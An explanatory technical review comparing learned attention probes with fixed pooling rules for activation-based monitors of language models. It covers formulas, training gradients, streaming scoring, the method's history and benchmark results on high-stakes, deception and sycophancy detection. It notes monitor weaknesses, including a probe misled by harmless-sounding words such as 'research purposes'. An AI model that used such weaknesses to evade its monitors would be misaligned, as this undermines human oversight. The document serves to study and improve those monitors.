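# Attention probes versus fixed-aggregation linear probes for language models

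## What does a probe read, and how do fixed rules combine many tokens?

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers first used probes to learn what information a network holds at each stage of its computation. More recently, developers have begun to use them as monitors that flag, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack or conversations in which bad advice could do serious damage. A probe needs very little extra computation because the language model already produces the activations while generating its answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes use about six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models that perform the same check about as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues,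 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to detect cyberattack requests.

A language model produces one activation vector for every token of a text, but a monitor needs one score for the whole text. The simplest way to combine the vectors is a fixed rule, such as averaging. An attention probe instead learns from examples how much each token should count. Fixed rules are the baseline that any learned weighting has to beat, and they differ more than would be expected of such simple rules.

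### Tokens, activations and linear probes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, splits "corkscrew" into three tokens (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026, *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*). Each token enters the model as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector a "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream is a running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

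An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. We write x_j for the activation of token j and n for the number of tokens in the text. McKenzie and colleagues probed only layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Each x_j there has 8,192 entries, so the input to their probe for a thousand-token conversation was about eight million numbers.

The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of an image classifier and prevented these probes from influencing the network. In ResNet-50, a network for recognising photographs, the probe's error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they measured. No layer can add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked, so the falling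 error means that deeper layers hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's success means the same thing in a language model.

For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe is logistic regression. It learns a constant b and a vector v of the same length as an activation. The token score, s_j = v·x_j, is the evidence that token j gives for the class. This dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. To turn a score into a probability, the probe adds b and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts v and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the true label, while the language model stays frozen. When each example is a single vector, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum,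 and a bad starting point can't explain a poor fit.

### A position is not a word

It is tempting to treat x_j as the model's representation of the jth piece of text. Above the input layer it is more than that. Language models contain attention heads, components which, in the account of Elhage and colleagues, take information from the stream of one token and write it into the stream of another. In a decoder model, the type that GPT and Llama belong to, information flows only forward: a token can receive it from earlier tokens and never from later ones. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy case with three tokens in which the last position takes 30.9% of its input from the first token, 44.0% from the second and only 25.1% from itself. (This attention is part of the language model. An attention probe has its own, which it learns separately.)

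Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used an experimental design that depends entirely on this mixing of information across tokens. They trained a deception probe on pairs of conversations. The opening instruction described an honest assistant in one conversation and a deceptive assistant in the other. The assistant's reply was an identical unfinished true statement in both, and the probe received only the tokens of that reply. Any difference between the two sets of activations must therefore have come from the earlier instruction.

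Models also seem to store information at positions where a human reader would not look for it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in activation space that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Erasing it at every position removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, and erasing it only at the commas removed 36%. Their models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, but Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, reported a compatible result across several model families. They trained a network to rebuild the preceding text from the activations at one token. It did best when that token was a determiner or punctuation mark and worst when it was a noun.

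So a single position can represent a long passage, and the strongest evidence may not be at the word a person would underline. This makes it harder to choose which tokens to include before pooling. Chat models wrap each message in template tokens that mark who is speaking, and these are identical in every example. Bajwa and Poesio found that template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in a training example of high-stakes conversations, and dropped them because they were diluting the average. That is sensible for a mean, but it is less clear that it is harmless in general, since the model may have gathered the content of other tokens at a token with no content of its own.

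### The fixed rules

Suppose a text has four tokens, with token scores −1, −1, 4 and −1. The third token is strong evidence for the class and the others are weak evidence against it. The five rules below start from these scores and leave out the constant b.

| Rule | Score S of the text | Result for −1, −1, 4, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | S = s_n | −1 |
| Mean | S = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n | 0.25 |
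| Maximum | S = max(s_1, …, s_n) | 4 |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | E_0 = 0; E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_(j−1); S = max(E_1, …, E_n) | 1.625 (with α = 0.5) |
| Maximum of rolling means | S = the largest mean of any T neighbouring scores | 1.5 (with T = 2) |

The results range from weakly negative to strongly positive only because the rules make different assumptions about where in the text the evidence lies.

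Last-token reading assumes that the model has carried everything relevant forward to the final position. This is possible in a decoder because the final token is the only one that can draw on the whole text. But the model gathers information useful for predicting the next token, which may have little to do with the probe's question. To make the assumption more likely to hold, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, appended a sentence asking whether the text contained harmful biological information and took the activation at the end of that sentence. This requires some extra computation, because the model has to process the added words.

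The mean assumes that evidence is spread over the text, with every token entitled to the same share, 1/n. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the scores or the activations:

(1/n)(v·x_1 + … + v·x_n) = v·[(x_1 + … + x_n)/n]

The right-hand side is the score of the average activation. The two sides are equal because a dot product distributes over a sum, so a researcher can store one averaged vector per text and train on that. The equality fails when a non-linear function is applied to each token before averaging. In the four-token example, the sigmoid of the mean score is σ(0.25) = 0.56, but applying the sigmoid to each token's score and then averaging gives 0.45, which is on the other side of one half.

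The weakness of the mean is dilution, where a signal carried by a few tokens is lost when averaged with many uninformative ones. If one token scores 4 and the other n − 1 each score −1, the mean is (5 − n)/n, which is 0.25 for four tokens, 0 for five and −0.95 for a hundred.

Under the maximum rule, by contrast, one high-scoring token is enough to flag a text, and no amount of surrounding text can lower the score. But each further token is another chance for a stray high score to push the text over the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how such chances accumulate. If each opportunity has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten opportunities and 64% over twenty. Gao's opportunities are an AI agent's repeated attempts at a task. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the false-alarm rate for a text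 should rise more slowly as tokens are added, but it should still rise.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses "max pooling" for a different operation, which takes the largest value of each activation entry across tokens and then classifies the resulting vector. If two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and v is (1, 1), both tokens score 1, so the maximum score is 1. The entry-by-entry maximum is (1, 1), which scores 2, although neither token has that activation.

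The last two rules sit between the mean and the maximum, and assume that evidence comes in a run of neighbouring tokens. Cunningham and colleagues proposed the exponential moving average for long prompts in which the dangerous part is brief. With their setting of α = 0.5, each new token gets half the weight and the average of the earlier tokens gets the other half, so a token's influence halves with every step. Starting from zero, one high-scoring token brings the average to half its score, and three in a row with the same score bring it to seven eighths. Cunningham and colleagues also apply the sigmoid to each token score before averaging, which limits how much any single token can contribute. Kramár and colleagues write the same rule with raw scores, as in the table.

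The maximum of rolling means gives equal weight to every token in the highest-scoring window of T tokens and ignores the rest. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used a window of 16. The rule is the same as the maximum when T is one token, and the same as the mean when T is the length of the text. Choosing T therefore means guessing how long the relevant passage will be.

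A probe can use one rule while v is being learned and a different rule when it scores a new text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions learned at the last token, applied them to every token, and kept the maximum score. Performance fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC, a measure of how well a probe ranks texts. This is evidence against applying a last-token direction at other positions, but not against the maximum itself, because no direction in that comparison was trained for the maximum. A mismatch can also be deliberate. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe with a plain mean and switched to a moving average after training, which gave better results than keeping the mean.

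Much published work picks one rule and never tests another. Agarwal (2026) makes this criticism in *PoolBench* of research that builds concept directions from activations. We have little reason to expect one rule to suit every question, because a request for malware may take up a single line of a conversation, while whether the conversation is high-stakes may depend on all of it.

### How to tell whether a probe works

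A probe becomes a monitor when someone chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of target texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. The pooling rules put their scores on different scales, so comparing them at the same threshold would be meaningless. For example, a threshold of 1 flags the four-token text under the maximum but not under the mean, and that difference doesn't show which rule separates the classes better.

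AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this by looking only at order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

If two positive texts score 3 and 1 and two negative texts score 2 and 0, the positive text scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

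A monitor with a high AUROC can still work poorly in practice. Nearly all the traffic of a public chat system is benign, so an operator needs a very small false positive rate, but AUROC averages over many thresholds that no operator would use. On a benchmark of high-stakes conversations, Gao measured an AUROC of 0.957 for a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the cases. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 and caught 43% at a false positive rate of 1%. Some of the most important comparisons for misuse detection therefore report error rates at a fixed threshold instead. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted sum in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

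The choice of test data matters at least as much as the choice of metric. A probe may learn a feature that merely accompanies the target in its training set, and a test set from the same source won't reveal the mistake because it shares that feature. Bajwa and Poesio guard against one such mistake in their data on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. In 29% of their negative examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that detects only agreement will misclassify them. The more general remedy is to test on data unlike the training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six datasets from other sources, including medical dialogues and posts about mental health.

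*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on 29 datasets. They reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998 when training and test examples came from the same mixture, but the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on datasets left out of training. Accuracy varied between left-out datasets with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, and depended more on the dataset than on the probe. So if one pooling rule beats another by one or two hundredths on a single test set, that is weak evidence that it is better, unless the advantage recurs on other test sets.

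## How does an attention probe compute its score?

An attention probe scores a text with two learned vectors. The value vector v gives each token a score, as in a linear probe. The query vector q sets how much that score counts toward the text's score. Training adjusts both vectors together using only one label per text, so nobody has to mark which tokens matter.

### The formula, step by step

For each token the probe computes a logit, which will determine the token's weight, and a token score:

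u_j = q·x_j

s_j = v·x_j

The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights:

a_j = exp(u_j) / [exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_n)]

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. The score of the text is then the weighted average of the token scores:

f = a_1 s_1 + … + a_n s_n

Adding the constant b and applying the sigmoid gives a probability, as in a linear probe.

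In the earlier example with token scores −1, −1, 4 and −1, suppose the query gives the third token a logit of 3 and the others a logit of 0. The exponentials are 20.1 for the third token and 1 for each of the others, which add up to 23.1. The third token therefore has a weight of 0.87 and the others have 0.043 each, so f is about 3.35, compared with a mean of 0.25 and a maximum of 4.

The attention weights depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, so the query needs no bias term. Because f is a weighted average of the token scores, it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The weights sum to one even when a text contains nothing relevant, so such a text gets a low score only if v gives low scores to the irrelevant tokens that receive the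 weight.

No weight reaches zero, so dilution still happens, but more slowly. If the example text grows by tokens that score −1 and have a logit of 0, the mean reaches zero at five tokens, while f stays positive up to 81 tokens and turns negative at 82.

Bajwa and Poesio describe the same computation in a different order. Their probe takes the weighted average of the activations and then applies a linear classifier to it. The result is identical, for the same reason as with the plain mean.

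*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) treats pooling and readout as two functions, so the same kind of readout can follow either a plain or a weighted average. Training an attention probe requires keeping every token's activation available, rather than one averaged vector per text, because the weights change whenever training changes q. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for their experiments.

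The extra vector adds little computation. If an activation has d entries, a linear probe has d weights and an attention probe has 2d, plus the constant b in each case. For Llama-3.3-70B, where d is 8,192, the attention probe has 16,384 weights. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it needs about 16,000 operations per token, or twice that if multiplications and additions are counted separately. Either figure is tiny compared with the roughly 140 billion operations per token that the language model needs. An attention probe also needs less computation than the model's own attention heads because it uses one query for all positions and all texts, and so computes only one logit per token. The model's heads compute a new query at each position and compare it with every earlier token.

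### Which fixed rules does it contain?

If q is zero, every logit is zero and every token gets a weight of 1/n, so the attention probe computes the mean. The best possible attention probe therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best mean-pooled linear probe. That guarantee doesn't extend to new texts or to the probe that training finds. For example, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe ranked texts worse than a mean-pooled probe.

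Now let the query point in the same direction as the value vector, so that q = t·v for some number t. Each logit is then t times the token's own score, and the highest-scoring token gets the most weight. In the four-token example:

| t | Weight of the third token | f | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Mean |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 1.38 | Softmax probe with temperature 5 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.90 | Close to the maximum |
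| Towards infinity | Towards 1 | Towards 4 | Maximum |

The second row is the softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues. It uses one vector, v, both to score the tokens and to weight them, and divides each token score by a fixed temperature before the softmax. With their temperature of 5, it is an attention probe whose query is always v/5, and it has only d weights. The drawback is that if training doubles the length of v to make the predictions more confident, it also doubles the gaps between the softmax logits, which moves the probe closer to taking the maximum token score. An attention probe with a separate query can change either without the other.

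A separate query also lets an attention probe give the largest weight to a token that counts against the class, whereas the softmax probe always gives it to the token with the strongest evidence for the class. McKenzie and colleagues show a text in which the word "jammer" has a high score for high stakes, but the query puts more weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classifies the text as low-stakes. This is useful if the surrounding words really make a request harmless, but it may also be a weakness, since anyone can add such words. The same probe failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", although McKenzie and colleagues don't establish that the query was the cause.

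Last-token reading is harder to reproduce, because the basic formula contains no reference to position. The query can pick out the final token only if something in that token's activation distinguishes it, such as a template token that appears only at the end. In 2025 Shabalin and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, published a version that adds a learned position bias w to each logit:

u_j = q·x_j + w·j

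As w grows, the weight concentrates on the last token, and as w becomes very negative, it concentrates on the first. Values in between can give a gradual decay. If q is zero and w is ln 2 (about 0.69), each token has half the weight of the one after it. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 has the same decay, but unlike the attention probe, the moving-average probe then takes the maximum over all positions.

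The effect of a bias that grows with position depends heavily on text length. With w = 0.01, the last token gets 1.2 times the weight of the first in a 20-token text and about 22,000 times the weight in a 1,000-token text. So a value of w that made little difference in short training texts could dominate the weighting in long ones.

### How does training find the query?

Training changes q according to the gradient of f, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each entry of q. Consider first what happens when one logit, u_k, rises slightly. Token k gains weight and every other token loses some. The derivative of a_k is a_k(1 − a_k), and the derivative of any other weight a_j is −a_j a_k. Multiplying each derivative by the corresponding token score and adding them up gives

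∂f/∂u_k = a_k s_k − a_k (a_1 s_1 + … + a_n s_n) = a_k (s_k − f)

Since u_k = q·x_k, the derivative of u_k with respect to q is simply x_k. Summing over all tokens gives the gradient for the query:

∂f/∂q = a_1 (s_1 − f) x_1 + … + a_n (s_n − f) x_n

Each activation's weight in this sum is proportional to its token score minus f, the text's current score. On a positive example, training increases f, so q moves towards the activations of tokens that score above f and away from those that score below it. On a negative example, both directions reverse. A token whose activation is similar in positive and negative texts therefore pushes q in opposite directions, and the pushes tend to cancel.

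In the four-token text with equal weights, f is 0.25. The multiplier a_j(s_j − f) is 0.94 for the third token and −0.31 for each of the others. Once the query gives the third token a logit of 3, the multipliers shrink to 0.57 and −0.19. They always sum to zero, so any component that all the activations share has no effect on the query. Because a_j is a factor in the multiplier, a token with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however informative its score. If the query puts most of the weight on the wrong tokens early in training, the gradient may therefore do little to correct it.

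The gradient for the value vector is simpler:

∂f/∂v = a_1 x_1 + … + a_n x_n

The gradient of the score with respect to the value vector v is the weighted average activation. Attention probes commonly start with a query at or near zero. EleutherAI's training code sets the queries to zero and the value vectors to random numbers. *ReLope* (2026), which uses an attention probe to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, starts its query near zero so that the probe begins close to the mean. A query that starts at zero can still be trained because its gradient depends on differences between token scores, and a random v already produces such differences.

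If v also starts at zero, every token score, f and the gradient for q are all zero. For a probe with a single head, meaning one pair of query and value vectors, the harm is small because v still has a nonzero gradient, so v moves at the first step and q can start moving at the second. The exception is a training set in which the average activation is the same for both classes, where v would stay at zero too. In a probe with several heads, all the heads would start identical, receive identical gradients and stay identical permanently, so eight heads could compute nothing that one could not. Random value vectors prevent this by giving each query its own gradient from the first step.

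Another drawback of learning the weights is that fitting q and v together is not a convex problem, so different starting points can lead to different probes. With q held fixed, fitting v is ordinary logistic regression on the weighted averages, which is convex. Bajwa and Poesio trained each attention probe from three random starts and averaged the scores. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each probe and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data.

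### Several heads and a shared network

A probe with H heads computes a separate weighted average for each head and adds up the results:

f = Σ_h Σ_j a_(h,j) (v_h·x_j)

Each head has its own softmax, so its attention weights sum to one independently of the other heads. A single head computes a weighted average of the token scores, so if the highest score is 4, it can return at most 4, even when two tokens have that score. Two heads with different queries can concentrate their weight on different tokens and add their scores for a total of up to 8. This should help when a class depends on a combination, such as a target system and a method of attack that appear in different sentences of a request. The number of learned weights grows in proportion to the number of heads, and eight heads on activations of 8,192 entries need about 131,000. To distinguish more than two classes, EleutherAI's probe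 keeps one query per head but gives each head a value vector for every class.

Kramár and colleagues add a multilayer perceptron (MLP) before the attention. This is a small neural network that alternates matrix multiplication with a function that replaces negative numbers by zero. The same MLP processes every token separately and turns x_j into a new vector y_j, and the heads then compute their logits and token scores from y_j:

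f = Σ_h Σ_j a_(h,j) (v_h·y_j), where the weights a_(h,j) come from q_h·y_j

The basic attention probe weights tokens in a non-linear way, but its token scores are still linear in the activations. The MLP makes the scores non-linear too, so the probe can detect a feature that no single direction in activation space captures. The MLP can also add many weights. For example, a first layer of 100 units on activations of 8,192 entries would alone have 819,200 weights, 50 times as many as the basic attention probe. If a probe this large does well, it is harder to tell how much of the computation the language model had already done.

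For long inputs, Kramár and colleagues either replace the softmax with a hard maximum for each head, which they call MultiMax, or apply the weighted average within short windows.

### Scoring a text while it grows

A monitor often needs a score before the text is complete. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses an attention probe to predict which answer a reasoning model will eventually choose in a multiple-choice test, with a new prediction after every token of the model's reasoning. To prepare the probe for partial texts, the researchers trained it on texts cut off at random points. A probe trained only on complete texts might score partial ones unreliably.

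The obvious method is to compute the softmax again whenever a token arrives. For a text of n tokens this means going through 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 terms, or about half a million for 1,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that it is enough to keep two numbers per head: the sum of the exponentials so far, Z, and the current score, A. When a token arrives with logit u and token score s, the update is

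Z_new = Z_old + exp(u)

β = exp(u) / Z_new

A_new = A_old + β (s − A_old)

Here β is the new token's attention weight within the text so far. The score moves from its old value towards s by that fraction of the distance. For the four-token text:

| Token | Logit u | Token score s | Z | β | Score A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 22.1 | 0.91 | 3.55 |
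| 4 | 0 | −1 | 23.1 | 0.04 | 3.35 |

The last value matches the result of the full formula. Each token takes the same small amount of computation, so total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Memory use stays constant because the probe can discard each activation after using it.

The method is exact because the query is the same for every token and every text, and because a new token in a decoder model never changes the activations of the tokens before it. The logits of earlier tokens therefore stay the same. Kramár and colleagues note that this argument fails for probes that stack several layers of attention pooling.

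The common 32-bit number format can't represent a number as large as exp(89), so a single large logit would break the calculation. Kramár and colleagues therefore store the logarithm of Z. At each update, they subtract the larger of this logarithm and the new logit before taking any exponentials, so every exponential is at most 1.

*Machine Learning on Sequential Data Using a Recurrent Weighted Average* (2017) had already used a running attention-weighted average in a recurrent network, a type of model that reads a sequence one step at a time.

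### Where did the method come from?

The formula for attention probes and its use on the activations of a frozen language model both predate the early 2025 study that Kramár and colleagues credit with introducing these probes. EleutherAI's article names the same study as the earliest use known to its authors.

In earlier attention mechanisms, the weights depended on both the input and the current state of the network producing the output. *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems* (2015) removed the dependence on the network's state. A learned function scored each position from its vector alone, a softmax turned the scores into weights, and the network used the weighted average of the vectors. Text classifiers soon adopted the idea. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (2016) applied attention first to the words and then to the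 sentences of a document.

In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) proposed learned weights as a replacement for mean and maximum pooling. On one task, predicting the age group of a tweet's author, their model reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a similar recurrent network with maximum pooling. They also computed several sets of weights for each sentence, which correspond to the heads of an attention probe, and added a penalty to discourage the sets from concentrating on the same words. But they trained the network that produced the vectors together with the pooling, so their classifiers' accuracy could not show what a language model already represents, which is the purpose of a probe.

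Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, took that step with a method called edge probing. They froze several language models, including BERT and the first GPT, and trained small classifiers to label words and phrases, such as the phrase that names the person performing an action. To combine the tokens of a phrase, the classifier multiplied each token's vector by a learned weight vector, applied a softmax to the results and used them to take a weighted average of the token vectors. They borrowed this way of averaging from Lee, He and colleagues (2017), who had used it in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* to find the most important word in a phrase while working out which phrases refer to the same thing. Lee and colleagues also passed each word through a small network before computing its logit, much as Kramár and colleagues later did.

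Edge probing therefore had a learned query, a softmax and frozen activations in 2019. Whether it counts as an attention probe is debatable, because it differs in two ways. It pools only over a phrase the researcher has marked, which for some tasks is a single word, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the activations. It also classifies the average with a two-layer MLP, where an attention probe uses a single value vector.

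In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-13B to detect hallucinations, which in their study meant statements that the source material given to the model did not support. Their "attention-pooling probe" has one learned query vector, a softmax over the response tokens and one linear classifier. Its formula is the same as the one at the start of this section, apart from the notation. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) follows their implementation and credits them with it.

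The study that EleutherAI names, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), appeared more than a year later. It mainly examined sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Probes on these features had seemed to do well when they could draw on every token of a text, beating the ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair, and when they allowed the ordinary probes to use attention pooling as well, the share fell to 8.7%. McKenzie and colleagues then used the probe from this study as their main monitor for high-stakes conversations, and Shabalin and Belrose extended it with several heads and the position bias. EleutherAI's statement accurately reports what its writers knew, but CH-Wang and colleagues have the better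 claim to the attention probe in its present form.

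## How much does learned weighting gain on ordinary-length text?

On texts between one sentence and a few thousand tokens, an attention probe's AUROC is usually within a few hundredths of the best fixed rule's, sometimes above it and sometimes below. It can beat a badly chosen fixed rule by more than 0.10. Which rule does badly varies by task, because it depends on where the evidence lies in the text.

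### Evidence spread over the text

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens to judge whether a conversation is high-stakes, which seldom depends on a single word: the last token, the mean, the maximum, the maximum of rolling means, the softmax probe and the attention probe. They trained each probe on about 8,000 synthetic messages, most of them 20 to 200 words long, and repeated the training from three random starts. On the development data, which they used to choose between designs, the attention probe had the highest average AUROC, above 0.95. The softmax probe and the mean were close behind, and the last token did consistently poorly. On the test data, the attention probe averaged 0.916 and the softmax probe scored slightly higher.

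We would expect this change of order if the two probes were about equally good. The best of several scores tends to be too high by chance. If six probes were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.013 too high on average. Errors on the same test texts are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but the leads are small too. The tie also suggests that a separate query, which the softmax probe lacks, helped little on this task.

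McKenzie and colleagues attribute the ranking to the mean, softmax and attention probes taking every token into account. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last token's activation can also draw on the entire text. The result does show that at layer 31 of 80, Llama's activation at the final position did not represent the stakes of the conversation in a form that transferred well to new data. On one dataset, of conversations between doctors and patients, the probes that used the maximum or the maximum of rolling means scored nearly as well as the better probes. A few specific words may be enough to classify those conversations, although the dataset's test set has only 86 examples.

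Bajwa and Poesio repeated part of this comparison on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and got a different order. On held-out messages from the training source, the attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 and the mean 0.993. On 2,984 real conversations, one of the test sets from the original study, the mean scored 0.774, the attention probe 0.755 and the last token 0.686. The 95% intervals for the mean (0.76 to 0.79) and the attention probe (0.74 to 0.77) overlap slightly.

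The order of the top two probes also depends on the metric. At a false positive rate of 1%, a strict limit that an operator might want, the attention probe caught 7.3% of the high-stakes conversations and the mean probe caught 5.1%, so both missed over 90%.

The attention probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 0.96 on the same conversations. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size may explain the gap of 0.2. I put less weight on size than they do, because McKenzie and colleagues also trained attention probes on Llama-3.1-8B, and these averaged 0.887 over the six test sets, only 0.029 below those on the larger model. The studies also differ in that Bajwa and Poesio used a smaller training set of 1,500 examples per class, dropped the template tokens, and read a different layer. The smaller training set matters most for comparing the rules, since the mean tends to do relatively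 well when examples are scarce.

Their deception probes give a similar result. The replies in each training pair are identical, so every token can carry a trace of the instruction that made the assistant honest or deceptive. One test set, with 54 examples, keeps this design. The other has 742 examples in which the honest and the deceptive reply also differ in wording. The table below gives the AUROC of the three logistic probes on data unlike their training data, so that only the pooling differs in kind:

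| Test set | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical replies | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, different replies | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic questions | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

On the two deception sets combined, the mean probe scores 0.722, the attention probe 0.685 and the last-token probe 0.571. The attention probe loses most on the second set, possibly because of length. The training replies had a median of six tokens, while the replies that Bajwa and Poesio print from the second set have more than 80. A query that learned to divide weight among six tokens has to divide it among more than ten times as many.

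The attention probe is never the worst of the three, but the table only partly supports choosing it to avoid a poor result. Its largest shortfall from the best rule in a row is 0.049, compared with 0.171 for the last token and 0.036 for the mean.

### Evidence in one place

The mean is the worst rule in the last row of the table, which covers the sycophancy data. In these templated exchanges, a professor states a belief and asks the assistant for its own, and the assistant answers in one sentence. In one training pair, the professor says that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply agrees and the candid reply names Kyrgyzstan, but the replies are otherwise identical. The evidence is therefore in the last word or two of a reply about a dozen tokens long, and the mean dilutes it with the shared opening.

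The attention probe could learn to avoid this dilution. In one example from Bajwa and Poesio, it gave 0.38 of its weight to the word that repeated the user's belief, where the mean would have given roughly 0.08. But the highest score on the arithmetic questions, 0.879, came from a last-token probe that involves no training. Its direction is the average activation of the sycophantic examples minus that of the candid ones. The same difference-of-means method with mean pooling scored 0.802, the lowest of the five probes in the study.

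These scores may measure something simpler than sycophancy. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, and so do 29% of the candid replies in training, because the user is sometimes right. Consider a probe that detects only agreement. It ranks a sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree, and ties with the remaining 29%. Its AUROC would be

0.71 + ½ × 0.29 = 0.855

The probes scored well above this on held-out examples from the training domains, up to 0.976, so they must have used more than agreement there. On the arithmetic questions they scored between 0.802 and 0.879. If those questions contain a similar share of honest agreement, a probe that detected only agreement would do about as well as the attention probe. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not rule out this shortcut. The comparison still shows which aggregation rules detect a signal at the end of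 a reply, but that signal may just be whether the assistant agreed.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares two tasks under the same fixed rules and finds a milder version of the same contrast. One task is to classify answers to factual questions as true or false, and the other is to classify reviews as positive or negative. Replacing the last token with the mean changed AUROC by −0.016, −0.007 and −0.013 for truthfulness in the three models tested, and by +0.006, +0.015 and +0.009 for sentiment. After correction for multiple comparisons, two of the three losses for truthfulness were statistically significant, but none of the gains for sentiment were. The paper suggests that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review.

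### Collections of many tasks

A single task can be chosen, knowingly or not, to suit one rule, so larger collections of tasks give a better idea of how often each rule wins. EleutherAI trained probes on three layers each of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, and measured accuracy on two groups of datasets. The first, MOSAIC, includes tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions, news articles and short biographies. The second comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an earlier study of probes that use only a few neurons.

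The mean generally beat the last token on MOSAIC, but the reverse was true on the Haystack data. A single-head attention probe beat the mean on the Haystack data but had mixed results against it on MOSAIC. With eight heads, it mostly beat the mean on MOSAIC too. Eight heads brought no clear improvement against the last token on the Haystack data, and those results were noisy. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to the mean or the last token, whichever suits the dataset.

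Part of the benefit of extra heads may come from the number of classes. Some MOSAIC tasks have dozens of classes, and each head in this design has only one query for all of them. Different words identify a question about a lost card and a question about exchange rates, but a single head has to find both with the same query. With more heads, the probe can use different queries for different classes. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. A yes-or-no monitor has only two classes, so it may gain less from extra heads.

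Kantamneni and colleagues used a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, and yes-or-no tasks with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Sparse-autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets when both used only the last token. Taking the maximum of each sparse-autoencoder feature over all tokens raised that share to 19.6%, and adding attention pooling to the ordinary probes lowered it to 8.7%. For each dataset, the researchers used a validation set to choose the method for each type of probe.

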